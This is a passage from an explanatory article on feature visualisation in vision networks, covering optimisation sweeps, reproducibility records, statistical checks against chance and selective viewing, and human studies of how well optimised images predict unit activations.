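Such software ages quickly. The toolbox's code last changed in January 2020, and running it requires a modified version of Caffe, an early framework for neural networks. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026. Sietzen's project page for LucidPlayground (*Web-Interface for neural network feature visualization*, 2019) was still online that September, with links to a demo and the source code. However, a tool may no longer work even if its page is still online. Winston Zhang started his *Feature Visualization* project to rebuild the examples from the 2017 article of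 the same name because the article's own notebooks no longer ran.

Ulrich and Fong (2024) also note in *Interactive Visual Feature Search* that most interactive tools handle only a few preselected models, and that researchers seldom use them because adapting them to a new model takes so much work. Anyone who wants to study their own network should therefore expect to build a simple viewer. Webb and colleagues built one for their blood cell classifier because they found it tedious to tune the optimisation settings by hand.

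### Live runs and precomputed runs

At 512 steps each, the 330 runs need 168,960 forward and backward passes through the network. If each step averages over 16 crops, as in feature accentuation, the network processes about 2.7 million images. At 48 seconds per run, the grid takes 4.4 hours on one H100 processor. Repeating it for 5,000 channels of Inception V1 would take one processor about two and a half years.

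Precomputing makes sense when many people will look at the same images, or when the researcher wants to compare the whole grid. The images appear at once, and everyone sees the same ones. The drawback is that the grid is fixed. Suppose it has targets for the wheel channel at every whole number from −2 to 8, and plates turn into wheels somewhere between 3.4 and 3.6. A slider over the stored images will show a jump from 3 to 4, and the user cannot tell whether the change is sudden or gradual. Adding more settings quickly increases the number of runs. Trying five penalty weights as well would raise it from 330 to 1,650.

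A precomputed viewer can also leave out units altogether. In 2024, OpenAI released a tool for exploring the dictionary entries of a language model. Willison (2024) noticed a warning in the tool that only 65,536 entries were available.

Live runs suit questions that come up during exploration. A 48-second run is too slow for a slider but acceptable for a button, and a run on a small network may take only a second or two. Watching the image form can also show when its content becomes fixed. The tool should finish every live run at the same step count as the stored runs.

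An interactive tool can also do the slow computation in advance and run only the quick part when the user asks for it. Ulrich and Fong's tool does this for photographs. The user highlights part of a picture, and the tool finds regions of other pictures with similar activations in a chosen layer. The activations for the whole collection are already stored, so searching 50,000 photographs takes about a quarter of a second on a modest processor. Other researchers can download the stored file and repeat the search.

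For sweeps, the equivalent is to store a coarse grid of results and start a live run when the researcher wants a value in between. A live run that continues from a stored image halfway through a neighbouring run needs only half the steps, but it may inherit plates or wheels from that neighbour, as in a chained sweep. The researcher should repeat any interesting result from the original seed before relying on it.

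### What to store with each image

An image without its settings is an illustration that nobody can check. The following record, with examples for the wheel channel, is enough to repeat a run:

| What to store | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Weights file and its checksum (a digital fingerprint) | Different versions can share a name |
| Input format | 64 × 64 pixels, values from 0 to 1 | Rescaling the input changes the activations |
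| Unit | Layer 3, channel 7, before ReLU, average over positions | Each choice changes what the run optimises |
| Objective | Squared distance from a target of 4, penalty weight 0.01 | The target alone does not define the run |
| Start | Seed image, or the parent run, step and optimiser state | Branches depend on all of these |
| Randomness | Random seed number and the list of shifts and crops | The number alone may not reproduce the list |
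| Procedure | Fourier values, Adam, learning rate 0.05, 512 steps | These affect which peak the run reaches |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, 32-bit numbers, processor model | Default settings and rounding differ |
| Result | Unrounded image and its activation for every unit in the layer | Later checks need both |

For a learned direction, the record also needs to include the dictionary. The network's name can be ambiguous. In its announcement, OpenAI joked about having to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 somebody meant. Library versions are easy to record. For example, a notebook for Lucid specifies version 0.0.5 in its install line.

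Compressed pictures are fine for display but shouldn't be the only copy. JPEG compression discards fine detail that may affect the network even if people don't notice it, so the compressed image can produce a different activation from the one the run attained. At 64 by 64 pixels, with 32 bits for each colour value, all 330 unrounded images take up only about 16 megabytes.

### What each comparison holds fixed

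The most basic comparison varies the target level and keeps the unit, seed and settings the same. If the researcher has ruled out the optimisation problems described earlier, a change in content suggests that the unit responds to different things at different strengths. Those things may still be related. For example, *Curve Detectors*, a study of Inception V1, reports that edges and angles weakly activate the network's curve detectors, and treats this as a natural result of how the network computes curves.

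To compare units in the same layer, the researcher uses the same seed and settings for each unit and sets each target at the same point in that unit's natural range. Differences between the resulting images then show how the units' preferences differ. For example, if one unit produces a wheel and another produces a clock, both images are round but only the clock has numerals, so the numerals are worth testing.

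Comparisons across layers are harder to interpret. A neuron in a deeper layer usually draws on a larger patch of the image, so larger shapes may reflect patch size rather than a more complex feature. Deeper layers also tend to need more optimisation steps, so the researcher should choose a suitable number for each layer in advance. The images cannot show that one unit is built from another. If a car channel seems to combine a wheel channel and a window channel from the layer below, the researcher still has to check the weights that connect them.

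When only the seed changes, differences between the images show which variations a unit tolerates or which of its facets each seed leads to. Yosinski and colleagues compared images from four runs with different random starts for a selection of units in each layer. The variation grew from layer to layer, with a large jump between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. They took this to mean that later layers tolerate more variation, but the pattern could also arise partly because the optimisation is less reliable in deeper layers.

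Changing the regulariser while keeping everything else the same shows what the method contributes. Yosinski and colleagues swept four regularisers separately, then tried 300 random combinations and kept four of the combinations. These ranged from fine detail to broad shapes, and from sparse outlines to filled pictures. They found that viewing all four together often gave a better idea of a unit than any one alone. But they chose the four after seeing the results, so content that all four share is weaker evidence about the network than if they had fixed the settings beforehand.

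Checkpoints are copies of a network saved during training. If the researcher uses the same channel number, seed and procedure on different checkpoints, a difference between the results shows how training has changed that channel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) used a related technique to watch features develop and diagnose problems with training. The researcher has to measure the channel's natural range again at every checkpoint, because a target of 4 may be ordinary late in training but unreachable early on.

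Channel 7 in one network has no particular connection with channel 7 in a separately trained network, so the researcher first has to match units, for example by how similarly they respond to the same photographs. Matching them by their optimised images would be circular if the aim is to show that the images agree.

Some units will have no match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also tested dictionaries of 4,096 entries, and 87.0% of the directions in one had a match in another trained with a different random seed. A comparison that includes only matched units should report how many it left out, since the models may differ most in the unmatched ones.

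### Which units does an image excite?

Search results can look alike even when their similarity scores follow different patterns. In one example, Ulrich and Fong searched a collection of chest X-rays for regions similar to a patient's enlarged heart, then for regions similar to the same patient's lung. The two sets of results looked only slightly different. But in the heart search, patients with enlarged hearts tended to score higher than other patients, while in the lung search, the two groups' scores were virtually identical.

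For optimised images, the simplest numerical check is a table of every unit's activation on every image. This example is invented. It covers three channels of the small classifier and measures activation in standard deviations above each channel's average on photographs:

| Image made for | Wheel channel | Clock channel | Plate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Clock | 2.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
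| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

Each row shows how specific an image is. The wheel image excites its own channel far more than the others, but the clock image excites the plate channel almost as much as the clock channel. The plate image barely excites the clock channel. A likely explanation is that the clock image contains a plain disc as well as numerals, and the disc is enough to excite the plate channel. Removing the numerals and measuring both activations again would test this. The table should include every unit in the layer, because an image may most excite a unit that the researcher had not considered.

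Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, turn this kind of table into a measure of distance between units. To compare the wheel and clock channels, they would take two pairs of numbers from the table. On the wheel image, the two channels have activations of r₁ = (6.0, 1.5), and on the clock image they have r₂ = (2.5, 6.0). The distance depends on the angle between these pairs:

d = √( (1 − cos(r₁, r₂)) / 2 )

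It is 0 when the pairs point the same way and about 0.71 when they are perpendicular. The wheel and clock channels come out at 0.45, and the clock and plate channels at 0.36. The formula gives the same result in both directions, so it does not show that the clock image excites the plate channel while the plate image does not excite the clock channel. It is best to keep the full table as well.

In the ResNet18 classifier, this method found an angle of almost zero between the "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" units and a right angle between "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier". Surprisingly close pairs can reveal problems. For example, the "broom" and "safe" units both responded strongly to some of the same photographs, which had only a watermark in common.

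Those results came from photographs, but Bykov and colleagues also use optimised images, which help when the available photographs lack what a unit detects. One unit in CLIP appeared to respond to *Star Wars*. Its optimised images showed this, but its top ImageNet photographs did not, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures.

The units' scales matter in either case. With photographs, Bykov and colleagues rescale each unit's activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without photographs, they have to use raw activations, and adding a constant to these changes the distance. In the invented example, adding 10 to every activation of the wheel and clock channels would cut the distance between them from 0.45 to 0.14 without changing which images activate each channel most. In practice, Bykov and colleagues report that the angles were usually similar with both kinds of image.

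Their method also averages over all the images made for a unit. If half of a polysemantic unit's images show cats and half show cars, a cat unit might have an activation of 6 on the cat images and 0 on the car images, giving an average of 3 that matches none of them. Giving each image its own row avoids this.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

The activation table says little about whether two branches really look different. For that, the researcher measures the distance d between every two restarts of a branch and takes the average. With n restarts, this is

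D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum covers each pair once. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) uses the same average to measure how varied a diffusion model's images are. The useful number is the average distance between the two branches divided by the average distance within them.

In another invented example, the distances between three restarts of the wheel branch are 4, 5 and 6, and those between three restarts of the clock branch are 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 5 and 6, so the average distance within branches is 5.5. If wheel images are on average 11 away from clock images, the ratio is 2, and the target makes a much larger difference than chance. If the clock channel is replaced by a similar wheel channel from the next layer, its images might vary as much as the clock images but be on average only 5.8 away from those of the first wheel channel. The ratio is then 1.05, and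 a visible difference between one image from each channel may be due to chance.

Branches in the same round of restarts share their random shifts and crops, which can make their images more alike. Two restarts of one branch always come from different rounds, so the distance between branches should include only pairs from different rounds. Reporting each branch's own average is also useful. If one branch gives nearly identical images and the other varies widely, the ratio can be near 1 even though the units behave quite differently.

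To check whether a ratio such as 1.3 could be due to chance, the researcher can swap the two branches' labels in some rounds and recalculate it. If the targets make no difference, the true labelling should give a typical ratio. Three rounds allow only four distinct labellings, so the true one will give the highest ratio by chance about a quarter of the time. Six rounds allow 32 labellings, which reduces that chance to about 3%. *Diverse Diffusion* (2023) had a similar problem with small samples when it compared methods for making generated images more varied. With batches of three images, it was hard to tell which method was best.

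*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to comparisons between networks and the brain. It compares trained networks with untrained ones that have random weights, then repeats the comparison with three more sets of random weights for each of four architectures. The gap between trained and untrained networks was larger overall than the variation between random sets, but some architectures varied much more than others. The variation in one architecture therefore can't be relied on to estimate the variation in another. The same probably applies to units, so the researcher should measure the variation between restarts separately for each unit.

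### What the distances miss

The ratio's reliability depends on how distance is measured. Pixel distance penalises small shifts heavily. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving them by one pixel reverses every pixel and gives the largest possible distance, though the two images look the same. A shared seed can make the measured distance small even between images with different content. In *The Journey, Not the Destination (2023)*, diffusion models trained separately on the same small photographs produced nearly indistinguishable pictures from the same noise. Generating images with a diffusion model is different from optimising them, but the result shows how strongly a shared start can shape the outcome. Using restarts from the same seed to measure the distance within branches compensates for much of this effect.

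LPIPS, a common perceptual distance, compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network. It tolerates small shifts better than pixel distance does, but layout still affects it. *FouRA* (2024), a paper on adapting image generators, notes that pictures with the same pose tend to get a lower LPIPS distance. A wheel and a clock of the same size in the same place could therefore get a lower distance than two wheels in different corners.

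*Determinism of Randomness* keeps LPIPS for differences in appearance and adds a distance between embeddings from a network such as CLIP for differences in meaning and composition. Using both is sensible for sweeps too, but CLIP embeddings may barely change with the angle of a curve, which could be the only difference between two curve detectors. Distances from networks trained on photographs may also be unreliable for optimised images. If the distances disagree, the researcher should report both and look at the activation table, which at least records how the units themselves respond.

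### Selective viewing

A viewer who wants to see a face will often find one. Suppose that 2% of the images for a unit look somewhat like a face by accident. Someone who looks at ten images has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of these. Someone who looks at 330 has a 99.9% chance and should expect to see about six or seven. These figures assume that the images are independent, which images from the same seed are not, but looking at more images still makes an accidental face more likely.

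Analysts who explore ordinary data face the same problem. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people a visualisation tool and artificial data with known correct answers. More than 60% of the insights they reported were false. The figure may not apply to optimised images, but there is little reason to expect people to be more careful with those than with charts. In *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) recall the statistician John Tukey's warning that it is "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

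The simplest remedy is to show the whole grid, including the dull and unreadable images. Yosinski and colleagues call some of their published images hand-picked, but a supplement shows one image for every channel in all five convolutional layers. Webb and colleagues show a hand-selected sample for each layer and all 64 channels for one layer. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers every unit in nine layers of GoogLeNet. For a sweep, the grid should have one row per seed and one column per target, with all the restarts in each cell.

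If each cell has space for only one image, the researcher should fix the rule for choosing it before looking at the results. The rule could be to take the image from the restart that reached the median activation, or the image closest on average to those from the other restarts. Either rule might select an ugly image, but it would be a fair example of what the procedure produces.

Hiding the labels guards against people seeing what they expect to see. The tool can call the unit "channel 7" instead of "the wheel channel", shuffle the images from two branches and remove their targets. Someone who has not seen the images before then tries to pick out the five wheel images from a set of ten. A person who guesses will get all five right once in 252 attempts on average. If people who can see the labels find the difference obvious but people who cannot see them do no better than chance, the labels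 produced the apparent difference.

The tool can also help by logging everything the user opens. Zgraggen and colleagues found that accounting for every comparison, including those that led nowhere, worked about as well as checking findings on a separate set of data. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, found that showing people the uncertainty in the data led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction. For sweeps, the tool could display the ratio of distances beside each pair of branches. Researchers can also guard against false discoveries by holding back some seeds. With ten seeds, they can explore five freely, write down what they expect the other five to show, and only then open them.

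## Whether the images can be relied on

Checking images from held-back seeds can confirm that a pattern repeats, but not that it has anything to do with how the network handles photographs, because the same procedure made all the images. The network may process optimised images quite differently from ordinary ones. Even if it doesn't, people who study the images may fail to predict what the unit will do. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly with images that push activation as high as possible.

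### Do optimised images take the same path as photographs?

A photograph of a cat excites a classifier's internal detectors for things like fur, whiskers and paws. If an image optimised for the "cat" output shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should excite many of the same detectors. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does.

They chose the output units of Inception V1, because there is no doubt about what those units should detect. In every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

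1. two photographs from the same category (average similarity S)
2. two photographs from different categories (D)
3. a photograph and an optimised image for the same category (V)

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the neurons in a layer by their activation for one image, does the same for the other image and compares the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. S is roughly the most that a good visualisation could reach, and D is what unrelated pictures reach anyway, so they rescaled the results:

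score = (V − D) / (S − D)

In an invented example, the correlation in some middle layer is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and an optimised image of a cat. The score is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1, which means the optimised cat resembles real cats barely more than an aeroplane does in that layer.

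Inception V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest of these produces 802,816 numbers. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten categories at random, made ten optimised images for each and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The similarity score stayed close to zero through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that photographs of cats were about as similar to optimised cat images as to photographs of flowers or pizzas. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The rise is only mildly reassuring, because the optimisation directly raises the "cat" score at the end of the network, which inevitably produces some resemblance in nearby layers.

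Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as colours and edges. But they found that the difference extended into middle layers, whose units respond to parts of objects and where an optimised image of a cat should resemble a photograph of one. They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

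That conclusion is stronger than the measurements justify. The correlation covers every neuron in a layer, including those that have little influence on the "cat" score. Photographs of aeroplanes are similar partly because they usually contain sky. An optimised image that shows wings without sky would lose that part of the similarity, but separating an object from its usual surroundings is one of the advantages of optimisation. The comparison also treats each position separately, so an image tiled with cat faces can score lower because no photograph has that layout. Weighting each neuron by its contribution to the unit, as VITAL does, and averaging each channel over positions would show how much of the gap remains after these corrections. The test covered only one network and one visualisation method, the recipe from *Feature Visualization*.

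### How far optimised images are from ordinary ones

A reviewer of the paper suggested a simpler explanation: any unfamiliar picture might take an unusual path. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but networks typically lose 10 to 15% in accuracy on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's categories. In both collections, photographs from the same category were still far more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to optimised images, except in the last few layers. A modest change in the kind of photograph therefore doesn't explain the result, but optimised images may simply be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is.

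The images are easy to tell apart from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small six-layer network to distinguish the two, and it was right 99.5% of the time on images it had not seen. The dataset included unfinished images from many stages of each run, so images from runs that stop early are recognisably artificial too. This fits what Borowski and colleagues saw when they stopped runs once the images reached the activation of the top photographs.

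A sweep can show at which targets the gap appears if the researcher also stores the activations of earlier layers, since the images alone don't reveal it. For the wheel channel, the researcher could calculate the score at each target, measuring S among photographs whose activation is near the target and D among random photographs. If the score were 0.7 at targets of 2 and 4, 0.5 at 6 and 0.1 at 40, the images at the lower targets would be much better evidence about ordinary photographs than the image at 40.

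A branch that starts from a photograph has an ordinary path at first, so the researcher can record the step where the score begins to fall. The gap does not always appear. In the feature accentuation experiment, images that stayed close to their starting photographs had activations much like those of other photographs in the category.

An image with a high score can still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network whose training photographs show cows only on grass. A unit may respond to the grass alone, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow standing in a meadow. This image would pass the check because it closely resembles the training photographs. A sweep would probably miss the mistake too, since cows could appear at every target. Branches from two chosen photographs are more likely to expose it. If an empty meadow already activates the unit and a cow on a beach does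 not, the cow in the visualisation is probably irrelevant.

### What a perfect visualisation could guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also approached the problem mathematically. Suppose the optimiser works perfectly and finds both the most and the least exciting image for a unit f. The complete visualisation is then

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

where x_min and x_max are the two images and f_min and f_max are their activations. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation. The question is whether any rule, however clever, can use these four things to predict the activation for a new image. The theorems judge each rule by its largest error on any possible image.

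One rule needs no insight at all. It always guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max, so its error never exceeds

(f_max − f_min)/2

According to the main theorem, no rule can guarantee a largest error below half the range unless the researcher already knows a great deal about the unit. For every rule and every unit, there is another unit of the same general type with the same visualisation, on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

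The proof compares two units whose activations match at the extremes but differ in between. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how wheel-like an image is, and two units both have an activation of 0 at one end and 6 at the other. The first stays at 0 up to the halfway point and then climbs steadily to 6. The second climbs steadily to 6 by the halfway point and stays there. Both can have the same visualisation, but for an image at the halfway point, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 6. Anyone who has only the visualisation must make the same prediction for both units, and that prediction will be wrong by at least 3 for one of them.

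A large enough ReLU network can compute any function made of straight pieces like these, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help. Nor does knowing that it belongs to a trained one, because there is always some set of training data that would produce the troublesome unit. The theorems for different assumptions are as follows:

| What the researcher knows about the unit | What the visualisation guarantees |
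|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is made of linear pieces | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It never falls, or never rises, as pixel values increase | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex (curves upwards like a bowl) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
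| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Useful predictions only if the limit is small |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | Exact predictions in some cases and no useful guarantee in others |
| It is linear with a single input, or constant | Exact predictions |

Geirhos and colleagues also tried the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The result is nearly the same, with no guarantee of a correct answer for neural networks in general, or even for convex functions.

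These worst-case results show that misleading units are possible, but they don't establish how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily learn, but they describe the actual frequency as an unsolved problem. The theorems therefore don't conflict with experiments in which people use visualisations to predict activations better than chance. A person's way of reading the images may work for many units in trained networks, but nobody knows how to tell in advance whether it works for a particular one.

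A sweep can distinguish the two units in the example. With a target of 3, the run for the first unit ends at 0.75 on the wheel-likeness scale and the run for the second ends at 0.25. If the researcher also knows that activation never falls along this scale, targets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 limit the error in estimating activation to 0.5, because any image between two neighbouring results must have an activation between theirs. But real images vary in thousands of ways, and few photographs lie between two images in a sweep. Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument extends to methods that return several images, since two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave quite differently near them. A sweep can therefore rule out particular mistakes about a unit, but it can't guarantee that the images are reliable in general.

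Using a common seed solves a different problem. In a two-pixel image, for example, one unit's activation could be the brightness of the first pixel and another's the darkness of the second. Both units reach their minimum of 0 when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and their maximum of 1 when the colours are reversed. The same pair of images can therefore describe both units, even though two white pixels give 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

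If both runs start from a grey seed and have a penalty on the distance from it, each pixel stays grey unless changing it helps. The first unit's branch therefore changes only the first pixel, and the second unit's branch changes only the second. Geirhos and colleagues also remark that regularisation could make linear units predictable in cases where the maximum alone does not.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its responses to photographs hardly change. Using targets below the maximum might expose some such alterations, but they expect that whoever made the alteration could adapt it to avoid detection. Neither sweeps nor branching runs dependably protect against deliberate deception.

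### Why Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations a useful tool for analysing what happens inside a network. They recommend using them to explore and form ideas, and other methods to confirm those ideas. They also advise combining optimised images with dataset examples, and ask developers of new visualisation methods to run the path check. In the longer term, they think researchers could get more reliable images either by replacing activation maximisation with something quite different or by building networks with a simpler structure that makes stronger guarantees possible.

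Newer regularisers address part of the criticism by keeping images closer to photographs. VITAL goes furthest towards meeting the path check because it optimises images so that their activations in earlier layers resemble those of reference photographs. A good result on that check would therefore be less impressive for VITAL than for a method that does not optimise for this resemblance.

Zhou and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of maximal images. They say a realistic image is not the same as one that helps people understand a unit, but they consider natural images a sensible reference because people can easily interpret them and the networks were trained on them. Four human raters scored the images for clarity on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' written descriptions also agreed slightly more for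 EnergyDPS.

This is good evidence that the images are easier to read, but it doesn't show that people learned anything true about the units, because the raters didn't have to predict any activations. Four crisp pictures of cows would get a high rating for clarity even if the unit responded only to grass.

### Early tests of human prediction

For more than a decade after Erhan and colleagues introduced the method, researchers mostly judged the images by eye. Borowski and colleagues then measured how well people could use them to predict the activations of inner units. Participants saw images that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1, usually alongside images that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activated it strongly, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

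In the first experiment, which had ten participants, accuracy was 82% with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, it was close to chance. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw just one strongly exciting image, accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

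The photographs had an apparent advantage because participants were judging other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test, since people mainly want to understand how networks behave on natural images. They also looked for other explanations, but experts did no better than beginners, and channels that the researchers had picked for their clear images were only slightly easier than random ones.

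The study showed that optimised images carry information about a unit. But the task was deliberately easy, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher could expect in practice. Borowski and colleagues also warn that a maximal image may omit features that excite a unit to only 70% of its maximum. A sweep with a target at that level could reveal those features.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested a claim made in defence of optimised images, that these images can isolate the cause of a unit's response and photographs cannot. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and to keep it as high as possible in the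 other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

The study tested 323 people online, and its main results come from the 250 who passed checks on attention and effort, 50 in each of five groups. Accuracy was about 67% for the group shown optimised images, and between 66% and 67% for the groups shown photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything except the important patch blurred. The group shown no examples still got 60% right. Simple rules did nearly as well as people with examples. For instance, always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gave 63%.

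Optimised images therefore did no better than photographs even on a task designed to reveal their supposed advantage, though here they did no worse. The square may have been too imprecise for some units, since it could cover several features or only part of one. Accuracy varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects.

A branch can make this kind of cause easier to see. If the researcher starts from the covered photograph and optimises it to reach the original activation, the run has to compensate for what the square removed. It may add a second wheel elsewhere, or strengthen a part of the image that the researcher had ignored. This experiment did not test whether people who see such branches predict the effect of a square more accurately.

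### Larger models and harder photographs

All these results came from Inception V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, to test whether later networks were easier to understand. Bigger networks might be, because they have room to give each feature its own unit. The researchers compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

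More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed all the quality checks. At least 63 reliable participants worked on each model, and their task was again to choose which of two photographs activated the unit more strongly. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every model. None was easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was by then nearly ten years old. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images for all the models. Optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more useful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less useful than photographs.

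The most important result for sweeps comes from a harder version of the task. In the first version, the test photographs were the ones with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, and kept the example images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images.

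A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. Even so, the maximal images were almost no help in recognising it. Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate cluster of extreme photographs with its own kind of content, which would have made the harder task unfair. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly towards the top. However, a smooth distribution doesn't prove that the content stays the same, because a unit could respond to plates with an activation of 3 and to wheels with an activation of 5, with no gap between them.

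A sweep could reveal a change like that. If the images at the 99th percentile show something different from the maximal image, the difference may explain why people failed. Otherwise, people must have failed for another reason, perhaps because some photographs contain the feature in a small or faint form.

### What the 2026 results change

The three older studies still show that optimised images help people predict a unit's behaviour no better than photographs do, and often less well. However, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. Participants also saw examples that excited the unit least, so they could sometimes find the answer by elimination. If those examples all showed corn and one of the two new photographs did too, participants could choose the other without knowing what the unit detected.

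To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the examples that most strongly activated each unit with photographs from the middle of its range, which give little information about what the unit detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 answers from 46 people).

The older results put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%. Subtracting each model's new baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so the order reverses. Rankings from the older task are therefore unreliable when the differences between models are small.

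The flaw doesn't explain why participants did better with photographs than with optimised images. They saw the least exciting examples with both kinds of image, so they could use elimination in either case. Borowski and colleagues also included conditions with only the most exciting images, and participants still did better with photographs. Sweeps and branches can't reveal this flaw, because it is in the test that people took.

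Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected to find the feature. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues also studied sparse autoencoder entries instead of neurons, to avoid polysemantic units. They collected about 13,400 usable answers from 377 people on nearly 6,000 entries from six vision transformers.

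Two of the transformers had learned from labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large collections of images. A heat map, which estimates how much each part of a photograph matters to the entry, determined the score for each click. Chance is 50. Because the score depends on the heat map, Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second way of making one:

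| Model | Median click score | Score with the second heat map | Confidence in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised and smaller | 80.3 | 69.2 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 3.68 |

With either heat map, all four foundation models scored below the supervised model of the same size. The smaller supervised model scored above all four with the first heat map, but below CLIP and DINOv3 with the second. Models that were better at classifying or segmenting images did not tend to score higher, though six models are too few to rule out a connection. This supports the 2023 conclusion that more capable networks aren't automatically easier to understand. It also goes further, because the earlier study found mostly insignificant differences between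 models.

The best predictor of a model's click score was how tightly its entries' activity clustered in one part of a photograph (rank correlation 0.91). People find it easier to learn what an entry detects when the heat map highlights an ear than when it covers half the scene. A sweep might show that an entry's activity is spread out if the images keep changing all over rather than in one place, but checking a heat map on ordinary photographs is quicker.

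People's confidence was a poor guide, since they were most confident with DINOv2, which had the lowest click score. A polished series of images could also inspire misplaced confidence, and a smooth sweep may even make an incorrect interpretation more convincing. Hiding labels guards against one source of error, but the viewer also needs to make predictions about new photographs and check how many were right.

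The study can't show whether optimised images help, because participants always saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and their heat maps. Among these four studies, the older experiments therefore remain the main evidence for comparing the two kinds of image. They used versions of the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, so their exact accuracies may not apply to newer methods. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, for example, MACO images helped people predict activations when the older images did not.

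### Do moderate targets and photographic seeds help people?

Moderate targets and photographic seeds keep images nearer to ordinary inputs, but this doesn't guarantee better predictions. None of the four human studies tested images optimised for a moderate activation. The failure at the 99th percentile is a good reason to try such images, since it shows that maximal images don't prepare people to make predictions about photographs below the extremes. Gu and colleagues also found that a language model predicted activations better when given weakly activating photographs as well as the top ones. This support is indirect, because the examples were real photographs and the predictions did not come from people.

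The evidence on photographic seeds is slightly more direct. In the feature accentuation experiment, people who saw an edited photograph did a little better than those who saw the unit's top dataset example. The experiment included no images optimised from noise, so it doesn't show that the photographic seed was responsible.

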